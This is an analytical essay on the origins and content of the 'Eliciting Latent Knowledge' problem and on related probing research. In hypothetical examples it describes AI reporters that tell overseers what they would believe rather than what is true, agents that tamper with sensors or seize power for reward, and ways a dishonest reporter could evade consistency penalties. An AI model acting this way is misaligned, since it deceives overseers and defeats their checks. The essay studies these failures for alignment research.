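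This counterexample depends on a limit on computation. Christiano and his co-authors require a solution to use only a little more computation than it would take to train the same AI without regard to honesty. They do not argue that people could never learn what the predictor knows if science went on indefinitely, and they admit that a builder might one day show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can. So when they say that the problem remains even if amplification and debate work, they mean that it remains for a developer working within that limit. Someone who thinks that developers could wait, or that governments could make them wait, has less reason to accept this step of the argument.

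The builder next tries imitative generalization, which uses gradient descent to search for the background knowledge itself. In the Bayes-net version, it looks for the change to the human net that would let people predict the footage best. The builder hopes that people would learn how transistors behave and keep their old concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the net that predicts best might have no variable for diamonds or, worse, might use a variable with that name for something else. People could then predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

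Researchers would at least have the neural net in front of them. Christiano and his co-authors compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation we live in, with a computer to run it on. It might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules, but perhaps only a few years to find ourselves in it once we had the code. They were not satisfied with this hope, because they wanted to say how anyone would recognise the right match between the code and familiar things. This is again the problem of ontology identification, which they treat as a special case of ELK. They could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest might lie in models that train other models or search for plans, and so acquire further hidden knowledge.

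### Penalising the human simulator

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps something about how they work can. The builder's other strategies add a penalty to training, which then minimises

loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. On the assumption that the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss on the answers, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

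The obvious penalty, on complexity, can favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model has a fixed size, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, which gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. In the report's Game of Life example, the predictor tracks individual cells and people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. The dictionary must record the exact pattern of cells that makes up each familiar object, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. People's rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly, so once the patterns are large enough, the human simulator takes less information to specify.

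A penalty on computation time can favor the direct translator. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to do inference across the human net, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion variables, looking things up also takes a lot of computation, so the translator keeps its advantage only if the training questions require inference that is very hard for a human simulator. Some inference is that hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but it would defeat the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, and left open whether cleverly chosen questions could overcome it.

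The builder can also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the forecast footage last, so a reporter that needs it is probably basing its answers on what people will see. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe.

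The breaker reverses the order of events. This robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, then steals the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it could still be stolen. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty encourages it.

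Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator relies on precise details of its predictor, for example that the diamond is in the room exactly when the 38th and 187th variables are equal, so almost any change to the predictor turns its answers into gibberish. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors. But a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and outputting nonsense for any other. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, for example as a few physical laws applied to a great many atoms.

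### A suspicious correlation

The penalties described so far apply to one question at a time, but the last one compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. Two nearly identical plans might both involve tampering, visible in one and hidden in the other. If a reporter mentions the tampering only where it is visible, its answers depend on what can be seen rather than on what happened.

A numerical example shows a subtler sign. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some set of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

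Let X be an innocuous-looking property of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt neighbouring memory, and then the camera, so given X it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and leaves the chance at 1%. Both still put the chance of stopping the robber at 1%. So, given X, the predictor's probability that the diamond will look safe is about 50%, and the person's is 2%.

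The direct translator outputs the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. In the example the two events are independent, so the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%.

The human simulator begins with the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe 50% of the time. It then works out what a person would conclude from that footage. The person thought tampering and a successful defence equally likely beforehand, so on seeing a diamond that looks safe they give each about 50%. The human simulator therefore reports 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for tampering and 25% for a safe diamond. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. A person who sees the footage gives the combination a probability of about (0.01 × 0.01) / 0.02, or 0.5%, and half of that is 0.25%. (Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for this last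 figure, but the rule they use for the others gives 0.25%. The argument works with either.)

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | about 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The last two rows match for the direct translator but differ widely for the human simulator. The human simulator's answers show a negative correlation between tampering and a safe diamond, although nothing in the vault causes one. Trainers can penalise this correlation without understanding what X does. They only need to know whether people underestimate or overestimate how often the diamond will look safe given X, which they can find out by questioning the reporter about many inputs. If people overestimate it, the correlation to penalise is positive instead.

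Christiano and his co-authors compare such checks to a result in complexity theory. A weak checker can verify far more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because neither knows what the other has been asked, which makes a false story very hard to keep consistent. They hope that honesty would also become the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

But a bad reporter could begin with the human simulator's answers, look for properties like X that will produce a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers to push the correlation the other way. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, which the reporter could get by running the enormous predictor many times or by using a model of intermediate size. If the intermediate net is twice as large as the human one and the predictor's is a trillion times as large, the reporter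 can use the intermediate one many times with a tiny fraction of the computation that honest translation might need. Christiano and his co-authors called this argument very far from watertight and thought that some other consistency check might still work.

The researchers first thought the core of the problem was to find *any* training objective that prefers the direct translator. By December they believed that several of these penalties do so in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. One idea they favoured was to combine penalties with imitative generalization. If a bad reporter has to translate honestly as part of what it does, people might be able to extract the translation and discard the rest. If the researchers had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and reject any action that even one reporter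 described as tampering. They would also use debate and amplification to improve the labels as far as possible.

The exchange of proposals and counterexamples continued after the report was published. At one point in the prize contest, the Alignment Research Center had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to approaches that were not in the report.

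### Christiano's route to the problem

The report's clearest statement about origins comes when it introduces amplification and debate. Christiano and colleagues explain that ARC was working on these issues because Christiano had explored obstacles to the two methods and now thought that the most severe difficulties would arise even if the methods worked. Note 32 lists nine examples of this earlier thinking, including both 2018 papers and the posts on informed oversight and obfuscated arguments, and refers readers to Christiano's blog for more. All nine concern amplification, debate or the supervision these methods need. This is weaker evidence about the problem's origins than it looks, because the note is there to illustrate work on amplification and debate, so anything else that had influenced Christiano would not belong in it.

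A paragraph on Christiano's "journey" starts with his fear that gradient descent might produce a "competent consequentialist", a model that plans effectively towards goals of its own. He therefore looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without creating the agent, which led him to approaches based on imitative generalization. Those approaches had an obvious weakness, the problem of ontology identification. Suppose the agent's goal involves something that is simple in the agent's own terms, such as what the camera will show. The agent can use its model of the world to pursue that goal. People who obtained the same model could not find the diamond in it, so they could neither use the model for their own purposes nor tell whether the agent's plan was dangerous.

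These two explanations are compatible. One of the nine works in note 32 is about consequentialism in HCH, an idealised form of amplification, so Christiano's fear of a scheming model was partly a fear about amplification. But anyone who trains networks by gradient descent could have the same fear without having heard of amplification. The later step is more closely tied to amplification, because Christiano had proposed imitative generalization to fill a gap left by amplification and debate.

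The plan for using a solution also comes from this programme. In the report's example, an AI called Cakey becomes extremely intelligent by being trained to bake delicious cakes, and eventually seizes power to make people give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, developers would use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that let a person with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be to run an opaque simulation of physics, and developers would then need ELK to find the people in the simulation and check that they were alive and well. People and their assistants could then score possible futures, and the developers could train a safer AI on the scores. Christiano and his co-authors saw ELK as the missing part of a plan that otherwise consisted mostly of amplification and related methods, and they thought it contained much of the plan's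 difficulty.

If amplification and debate had never existed, the report could still have included the vault, the two reporters and the failure of training on easy cases, because these require only a predictor and some human labels. It could also have included the human operator and every penalty. The main loss would be the argument that more knowledgeable labellers are not enough. Without it, a reader could reasonably respond to the vault example by saying that the labellers need better help, and might never consider the version of the human simulator that knows all the science people could feasibly do. Amplification research therefore contributed most to the claim that the problem is hard, and less to the statement of the problem itself.

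Neither amplification nor probing requires researchers to seek a worst-case solution, and that demand has a partly separate history. Christiano and his co-authors say their method is essentially one he had described before, and relate it to a "methodology of foreseeable difficulties" that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI set out in 2015. They list differences from Yudkowsky's, including that they are more open to strange counterexamples and do not claim their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

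### Interpretability without probes

The words "probe" and "probing" do not appear in the report or its 114 notes, but the appendix on related work discusses mechanistic interpretability, citing work by Cammarata and others as an example. If researchers understood a network's workings well enough, they could read what it knows directly from its internals. But even in the easy case where a single neuron seems to track whether the diamond is there, they would have to check that it did not instead track whether a *person* would think the diamond was there.

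Christiano and colleagues think the important questions are how complicated interpretations will have to become and how researchers can tell which ones are right. When a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter or an interpretability tool can easily produce the structure that people are looking for even if it isn't there. Researchers would have to check interpretations for consistency and judge which were least likely to be invented. These checks would amount to the same kind of penalties that the builder proposes, and anyone who could define them fully would have a plausible solution to ELK. This is why they call interpretability and their own approach "extremely closely related". They see method as the main difference, since interpretability researchers usually study how existing networks happen to work.

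Probing researchers had already met a version of the same worry. Belinkov's 2021 review describes how a classifier can score well without having found what the network uses. The reporter is very like a probe, since engineers train both on labelled examples to extract facts from another model's internal computation. To explain the penalty on late variables, Christiano and his co-authors compare it to attaching a question-answering part at every layer of a network and preferring the earliest that works. Alain and Bengio had attached linear probes layer by layer five years earlier. But the reporter answers in ordinary language and can be as complicated as it needs to be, whereas probing researchers often keep their classifiers simple on purpose.

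The related problem statements that Christiano and his co-authors discuss all come from AI safety research. They may have omitted the probing literature because they did not know it well, because they thought it irrelevant given that probing researchers already had the right answers for their labels, or perhaps for another reason. The report does not show which. It introduces the reporter in the usual terms for adapting a trained network to a new task, with engineers adding a second "head" to the predictor and fine-tuning it. The resemblance to a probe suggests that people can arrive at a probe-like device from different starting points, but the report gives no sign that probing helped to produce the problem.

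The problem's name is poor evidence of where the idea came from. The three authors considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification", after the older problem. They discussed this with other alignment researchers, including some at MIRI, and decided that their focus was different enough to justify a new term. They also wanted a term that would mean more to readers who think mainly about machine learning, which is why "latent knowledge" sounds like something from the study of neural representations.

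### How far to trust the account

People who describe how they reached an idea tend to leave out false starts and influences they have forgotten. They also know their own earlier work better than anyone else's. Christiano's account is a single paragraph, written to explain a choice of research topic. Nobody was yet asking whether probing deserved some of the credit, so he had little reason to slant the account against it or to try to recall its influence. The paragraph covers only one of the three authors. Neither Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, nor Xu says how they came to the problem.

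Most of the account can be checked against what Christiano published at the time. The posts on informed oversight, inaccessible information and imitative generalization appeared in that order between 2016 and 2020, before ELK had a name, so nobody could have arranged them to fit its history. The posts from mid-2021 then state most of the problem. This record strongly supports the later part of the account but gives less support to the beginning, because the posts are mainly about models that hide or misreport facts and much less about the fear of a model with its own goals.

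The Alignment Research Center is also modest about what was new in the report. In its announcement, it describes the main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important. But it credits only people in its own field, so these credits don't show that its researchers had looked outside that field.

Even if Christiano remembered his thinking perfectly, we would not know what he or anyone else would have thought without amplification. The abstract of a talk he gave under the report's title, in a series held at Harvard and MIT, has some bearing on this. He introduces the problem through a video model that works out the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame, and asks how to get such a model to answer questions honestly. The abstract mentions neither amplification nor debate. A probing researcher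 could have followed every sentence and tested for the positions and velocities with a linear classifier. But explaining a problem is usually easier than discovering it, and researchers can label positions and velocities.

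## Had the problem already been stated outside both lines of work?

People outside both lines of work had already stated much of the problem. In an appendix on related work, Christiano and colleagues list earlier statements of it, most of them by people at MIRI. The oldest is from 2011, before the first work on amplification, debate or linear probes, and one from 2016 comes close to stating the full problem.

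### Goals that outlast a model of the world

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers defined its goal in terms of a model of the world they understand. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer mean anything. For example, programmers might tell an agent that knows classical physics to keep a room at some temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

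The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models include. De Blanc objects that people care about changes in the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may try to manipulate the signal. He instead looks for a way to translate states of the new model into states of the old one.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Let T₀ˣ be the old model's probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A₀ its probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the same things for the new model. The method searches for a map φ from new states to old ones, and a map ψ in the other direction, that minimise

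Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The sum follows de Blanc's description in words, but his printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term. The sum is small when either model can replace the other with little error. For example, you can translate a new state into an old one, predict the effect of an action in the old model, translate back, and get nearly the right answer.

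De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's first model has four positions and its second has five. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten runs matched the ends correctly and split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. Under the translated goal, the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

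Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample that also applies to the vault. Suppose that in the AI's model a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera so well that it is certain to keep showing a diamond. The human model has two possible translations of this, "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone and the camera is hacked". As an invented figure, suppose people expect a hacked camera to show a glitch 10% of the time. Translating the theft as "hacked" then adds ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, to the sensor divergence, while translating it as "safe" adds nothing. The method therefore tends to map a tampered scene to the scene the tampering imitates.

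De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would need too much computation for large models. Of ELK's four claims, he assumes the first, that the AI's model carries information about the world. He touches on the second when he remarks that programmers may not understand a model an agent has learned. His paper lacks the third, because it involves no training on human labels, and it sets no worst-case standard.

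Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, approached the subject through AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter had defined and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Soares objects that such an agent pursues rewards that reach it through its senses, whereas a real agent must achieve goals in a world that contains it. He also warns against building today's physics into an agent, since the world once looked Newtonian. This gives some support to ELK's second claim, because an AI might learn physics that its programmers don't know. But Hutter's set-up involves neither gradient descent nor a reporter, and Soares's questions about it are far more general than whether a diamond is in a room.

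Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, gives the more concrete example of an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make diamond. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even this definition may fail, because the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis written outside MIRI at the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many different problems, some much harder than others.

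### A strawberry and a button

Yudkowsky made the third claim, that training on human labels may teach a model what humans believe, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page last edited in September 2016. In his example, people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. User1 places objects in front of the AI's webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each label ends a causal chain that runs from the strawberry farm through the strawberry and User2's judgement to her finger on the button. The people mean to teach the AI about the strawberry, but other links in the chain also fit the labels. An AI that has learned "whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry" may later make a convincing plastic one. If it has learned "whatever gets the button pressed", it may build a small robot to press it.

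Yudkowsky argues that these wrong concepts can fit the labels better than the right one. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A concept that includes the control room floor can explain this label, but nothing about strawberries can. Concepts from late in the chain can account for earlier events, but not vice versa. Experiments don't help either, because User2 will say yes if the AI tests its understanding by showing them a plastic strawberry.

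One of his possible remedies is to keep the AI close to its training examples, perhaps by having it buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another is to forbid the learned concept from passing through the AI's model of User2, because that route is too complicated or too late in the chain. He worried that a capable AI might get around the ban by using properties of the object so intricate that they amounted to a hidden model of User2, but he did not think the problem looked impossible. The penalties on complexity and late variables in the 2021 report develop similar ideas, as Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge.

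So the first three claims were together in one place five years before the report. Yudkowsky only partly makes the fourth. He asks what happens in the limit of advanced intelligence, but one of his remedies needs a learning algorithm that builds its model of causes in a predictable way, an assumption ELK's fourth claim rules out. The page also has no reporter, since the AI learns a target to aim at and nobody asks it questions.

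Christiano and colleagues say this is essentially their own first counterexample, the human simulator, which they see as the central difficulty of both ontology identification and ELK. They differ from Yudkowsky over where to start. He concentrates on bad labels such as the scarf, which they expected to be manageable. For instance, trainers could penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, or train an AI critic to point out where a labeller might be wrong. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. But correcting every label would still leave ELK unsolved, because the human simulator fits perfect labels too.

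### Fooling every sensor at once

The same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) included a related problem, "generalizable environmental goals", in a MIRI research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their example, an AI learns to put food in a room from a camera, a set of scales and a person who labels the readings. If it can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person, nothing in the training data distinguishes this trick from real food. Taylor and colleagues expected that adding sensors would not work for long. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* later gave the same reason for not relying on more cameras.

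Arbital's *Environmental goals* turns this into a toy problem. E₁ is what people want, such as a real apricot on a plate, and E₂ to Eₙ describe the rest of the environment. The agent receives a complicated sensor reading S and a reward R. At first its range of actions is narrow, some of the other variables stay at zero, and R always equals E₁. Later its range widens, those variables start to change, and the agent finds easier ways to get R when E₁ is zero. A solution must produce an agent that keeps working towards E₁ and uses its new abilities to do so.

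This has the same structure as the vault. As a starting point, the page suggests assuming the environment is a Bayesian network, an assumption the ELK report later made about the predictor. It also suggests a form of training by generalisation, which involves widening the agent's range several times while an extra signal marks fake successes, then switching the signal off to see whether the agent still avoids faking. In a comment on the page, Yudkowsky says this would be easier to try with existing software but might only teach the agent not to tamper with its own reward.

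The problem of environmental goals therefore includes the second claim and most of the third, but its aim is an agent that pursues the right thing. An honest reporter would be one way to get such an agent, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its own problem as a possible approach to environmental goals. Of the older work, Taylor and colleagues' paper also comes closest to the fourth claim. They consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the AI never discovering some fact. Their demand concerns how capable the AI may become, though, while ELK's concerns how the AI may represent what it knows.

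### Concepts that may correspond to nothing

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from a person's model of the world, whereas de Blanc started from an AI's. Wentworth treats the person as choosing actions to maximise expected utility, where utility depends on variables in that model. Most of these variables are latent, such as whether a stranger is happy, so the person infers them or never thinks about them. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, these variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

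Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place in a country that hardly appears in the pictures, so people fail to notice it. If they give low rankings only to worlds where they see mass graves in the news, the AI may learn that they want genocides kept out of the news. Asking them to rank the AI's actions is no better. People can't work out all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

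This contains the second claim and a form of the third, since the AI learns people's estimates of what they value from their rankings. The first is mostly implicit, and gradient descent, a reporter and a worst-case standard are all missing. Wentworth also takes on a harder question than "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that "ghost" could refer to.

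Christiano and colleagues leave out cases where the human concept is too poor to make the right answer clear. In one of their examples, people blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and the AI knows about viruses. They would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure. They would count it as a failure if someone secretly replaced a chair with an identical one and the AI said that the chair looked the same because nobody had touched it. They hoped that answering plain questions like this would be enough for safety, because if AI can keep people safe and able to grow wiser, people can settle the hard questions later.

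### What ARC added and whom it credited

The ELK report lists three differences between its problem and older work on ontology identification. The first is the restriction to plain questions. The second is that the report studies a model trained by gradient descent, while earlier writers discussed an agent whose model changes as it learns, though the report describes this as mostly a difference of framing. The third is that the report expresses less confidence that the inside of a predictor would look like a model of the world at all.

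The third difference also helps explain why they rejected the title "narrow ontology identification". They thought ontology identification was very hard to define precisely, because nobody has a clear way to distinguish an AI that reasons with a model of the world from one that does something stranger, such as training further models inside itself. They admitted that ontology identification might still be the better research target because it is narrower.

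They think MIRI's researchers deserve "significant epistemic credit", which is a reason to respect those researchers' judgement. It doesn't show that Christiano learned of the problem from them, although he knew its older name by June 2021.

### A known problem and a new route to it

These texts make it hard to defend treating amplification and probing as the only possible origins. The problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones came from neither, and by 2016 Yudkowsky had explained why training on human labels might give an AI the wrong concept. De Blanc's paper did not depend on amplification research, and quite possibly Yudkowsky's page did not either.

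The older line of work had ties to Christiano's, however. Taylor and colleagues cite him repeatedly in their section on informed oversight, just before the one on environmental goals, and say that conversations with him inspired some of their topics. *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares his proposal for agents that seek human approval of each action with possible approaches to environmental goals. MIRI's work from 2016 onwards is therefore poor evidence of what people would have written without him. De Blanc's paper is much better evidence because it came before any of this, but it contains less of the problem.

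On balance, amplification research seems more like one way of reaching a known problem than the origin of it. Christiano ran into the problem again while working on imitative generalization, and his earlier work gave him a reason to think that better-informed labellers would not remove it. He also helped to get many people working on it. Arbital's toy problem carried a note that it had not been tested, whereas ARC's report led to dozens of proposals within months. Some of that interest must have come from the prize money and the clarity of the vault example, neither of which required amplification. The older texts also make probing a more plausible route to the problem, because a probing researcher who began to distrust human labels could have found the third claim on a public website from 2016 onwards.

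## What had probing studies asked and found by the end of 2021?

Probing researchers seldom had reason to distrust their labels, because they mostly asked about things people could already check, such as the tense of a verb or whether a chess player is threatening checkmate. They wanted to know whether networks represented these things too. By the end of 2021 they had found that networks often did, even a chess program stronger than any person. They had also argued for several years about what such a finding proves, and part of that argument is close to the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator.

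### From a sentence to a score

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues studied sentence encoders in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). These are networks that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers, usually after training on another task such as translation. One of the paper's ten tests was whether the tense of the sentence's main verb could be recovered from this list.

They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to label each main verb as past or present. They ran every sentence through the encoder and recorded its output. Then they trained a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from that output, using 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The encoder's weights did not change. The probe's score is the share of test sentences it classifies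 correctly. No labelled verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe cannot succeed by remembering that "announced" is past tense.

Guessing gets 50% on this test, but a simple classifier that used only which words were in the sentence, with no encoder, got 77.7%. It could do this because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one in the sentence, so a probe could do well even if the encoder did not identify the main verb.

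The labels were imperfect too. One researcher checked 200 sentences and found that the parser had labelled the tense correctly in 85% of them, which the team took as a reasonable upper limit on a probe's score. But a probe could exceed that limit by learning the parser's mistakes. On 10,000 test sentences, a classifier that always gave the true tense would match about 8,500 labels, while one that copied the parser would match all 10,000. The human simulator has the same advantage over the direct translator when people mislabel clips of the vault. This hardly matters for tense, because anyone who doubts a label can read the sentence.

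Alain and Bengio had explained two years earlier what a rising score from layer to layer means. A network cannot add information about its input. If X is the category of a picture, Y the activations at one layer and Z those at a later layer, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Yet their probes did better at later layers. They compare a photograph of a lion with a file of raw code for the same picture. Only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to escape. A probe therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can use the information in a layer, which is different from how much information there is. Even random processing can make information easier to use. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random layers that had had no training cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. For this reason, researchers often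 run the same probe on an untrained network and compare the scores.

### Syntax trees and zebra stripes

In 2019 Hewitt and Manning looked for a whole structure instead of a single label. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog that chased the cats sleeps", "dog" and "sleeps" are five places apart in the sentence but only one link apart in the tree. Hewitt and Manning's probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences, so that the squared distance

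‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of links between words i and j, whose activations are hᵢ and hⱼ. They could rebuild much of the tree from the activations of ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time, and much less of it from simpler baselines.

Kim and colleagues had applied linear classifiers to image models the year before. They trained one to separate a network's activations for pictures of stripes from its activations for random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the network's vector for "striped". For each zebra picture, they then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. The share of pictures for which it would shows how much the score depends on stripes. Anyone with examples of another concept can repeat this for that concept.

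### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe has weights of its own, so it might learn to do the task instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it fixed. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears, and "quickly" as a plural noun. No network has a reason to represent these tags, so they expect a probe to learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

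selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

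Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted the idea to probe language models for geographical facts, such as which countries share a border, and shuffled the answers to make control tasks. For numerical questions, it reported 1 − (probe error / control error), so a probe error of 2 and a control error of 8 would give 0.75. Researchers still use the check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a way to interpret a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions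 for Direct Answers* (2026) gives random labels to positions in a model's written reasoning to test whether its probes detect more than how far the reasoning has progressed.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got 74.48% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind selectivity that a high score on the control task must be due to the probe. A network may well represent which word it is reading, and the control task requires little else.

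Voita and Titov proposed another measure in 2020, based on how many bits it takes to send somebody the labels when they already have the activations. Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two possible values each. Without a probe, they take 1,000 bits. The sender can instead send some labels in full, let the receiver train a probe on them, and then send only what the probe fails to predict. If 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the total is

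100 + 900 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 237 bits.

If the probe needs 500 labels to become that good, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first learned the property much more easily. Voita and Titov reported that this measure could distinguish real tags from random ones even when accuracy could not.

These checks don't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2020 with *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear classifier could find the property. Then they checked whether the model had become worse at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property. Belinkov's 2021 survey covers this argument and adds a limitation that matters more for ELK: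 researchers have to choose a property in advance and need data annotated with it.

### An empty chest

A text often implies facts that it never states. For example, if a chest contains only a key and somebody takes the key out, the chest is then empty. *Dynamic Entity Representations in Neural Language Models* (2017) criticized the language models of the time for not explicitly keeping track of people and things, and introduced one designed to do so. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) asked whether two later models, BART and T5, had learned to do this from text alone.

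Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people give instructions to pour, drain or mix the contents of beakers. TextWorld is a text adventure game with rooms, containers and objects. They trained each model to predict what comes next in these texts, then froze its encoder. The probe was a linear classifier that took two inputs, the model's encoding of a proposition such as "the chest is empty" and the model's activations at the words for the chest. It labelled the proposition as true or false, and in TextWorld it could also label it as unknown.

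The table shows how often everything came out right about a single beaker or object (or pair of objects), and about the whole situation.

| | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: whole situation | TextWorld: one object or pair | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
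| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The trained model clearly carried information that the baselines lacked, though the advantage was modest for single beakers. Most of it came from the model's original training on ordinary text. In Alchemy, a beaker's contents could be read from the model's representations of the words describing that beaker, while representations of the words describing other beakers did little better than a guess. Location mattered much less in TextWorld, where reading one object's state from the words for another reduced T5's whole-situation score only from 53.8% to 50.4%.

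Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They wrote two versions of an Alchemy text, one that empties the first beaker and one that empties the second. In the model's activations for the first version, they replaced the part describing the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other version. The new activations matched no real text, but they should represent both beakers as empty. With these activations, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% before the swap. For BART the figures were 57.7% and 20.4%. This is much better evidence that the models act on what they represent than a probe's score is.

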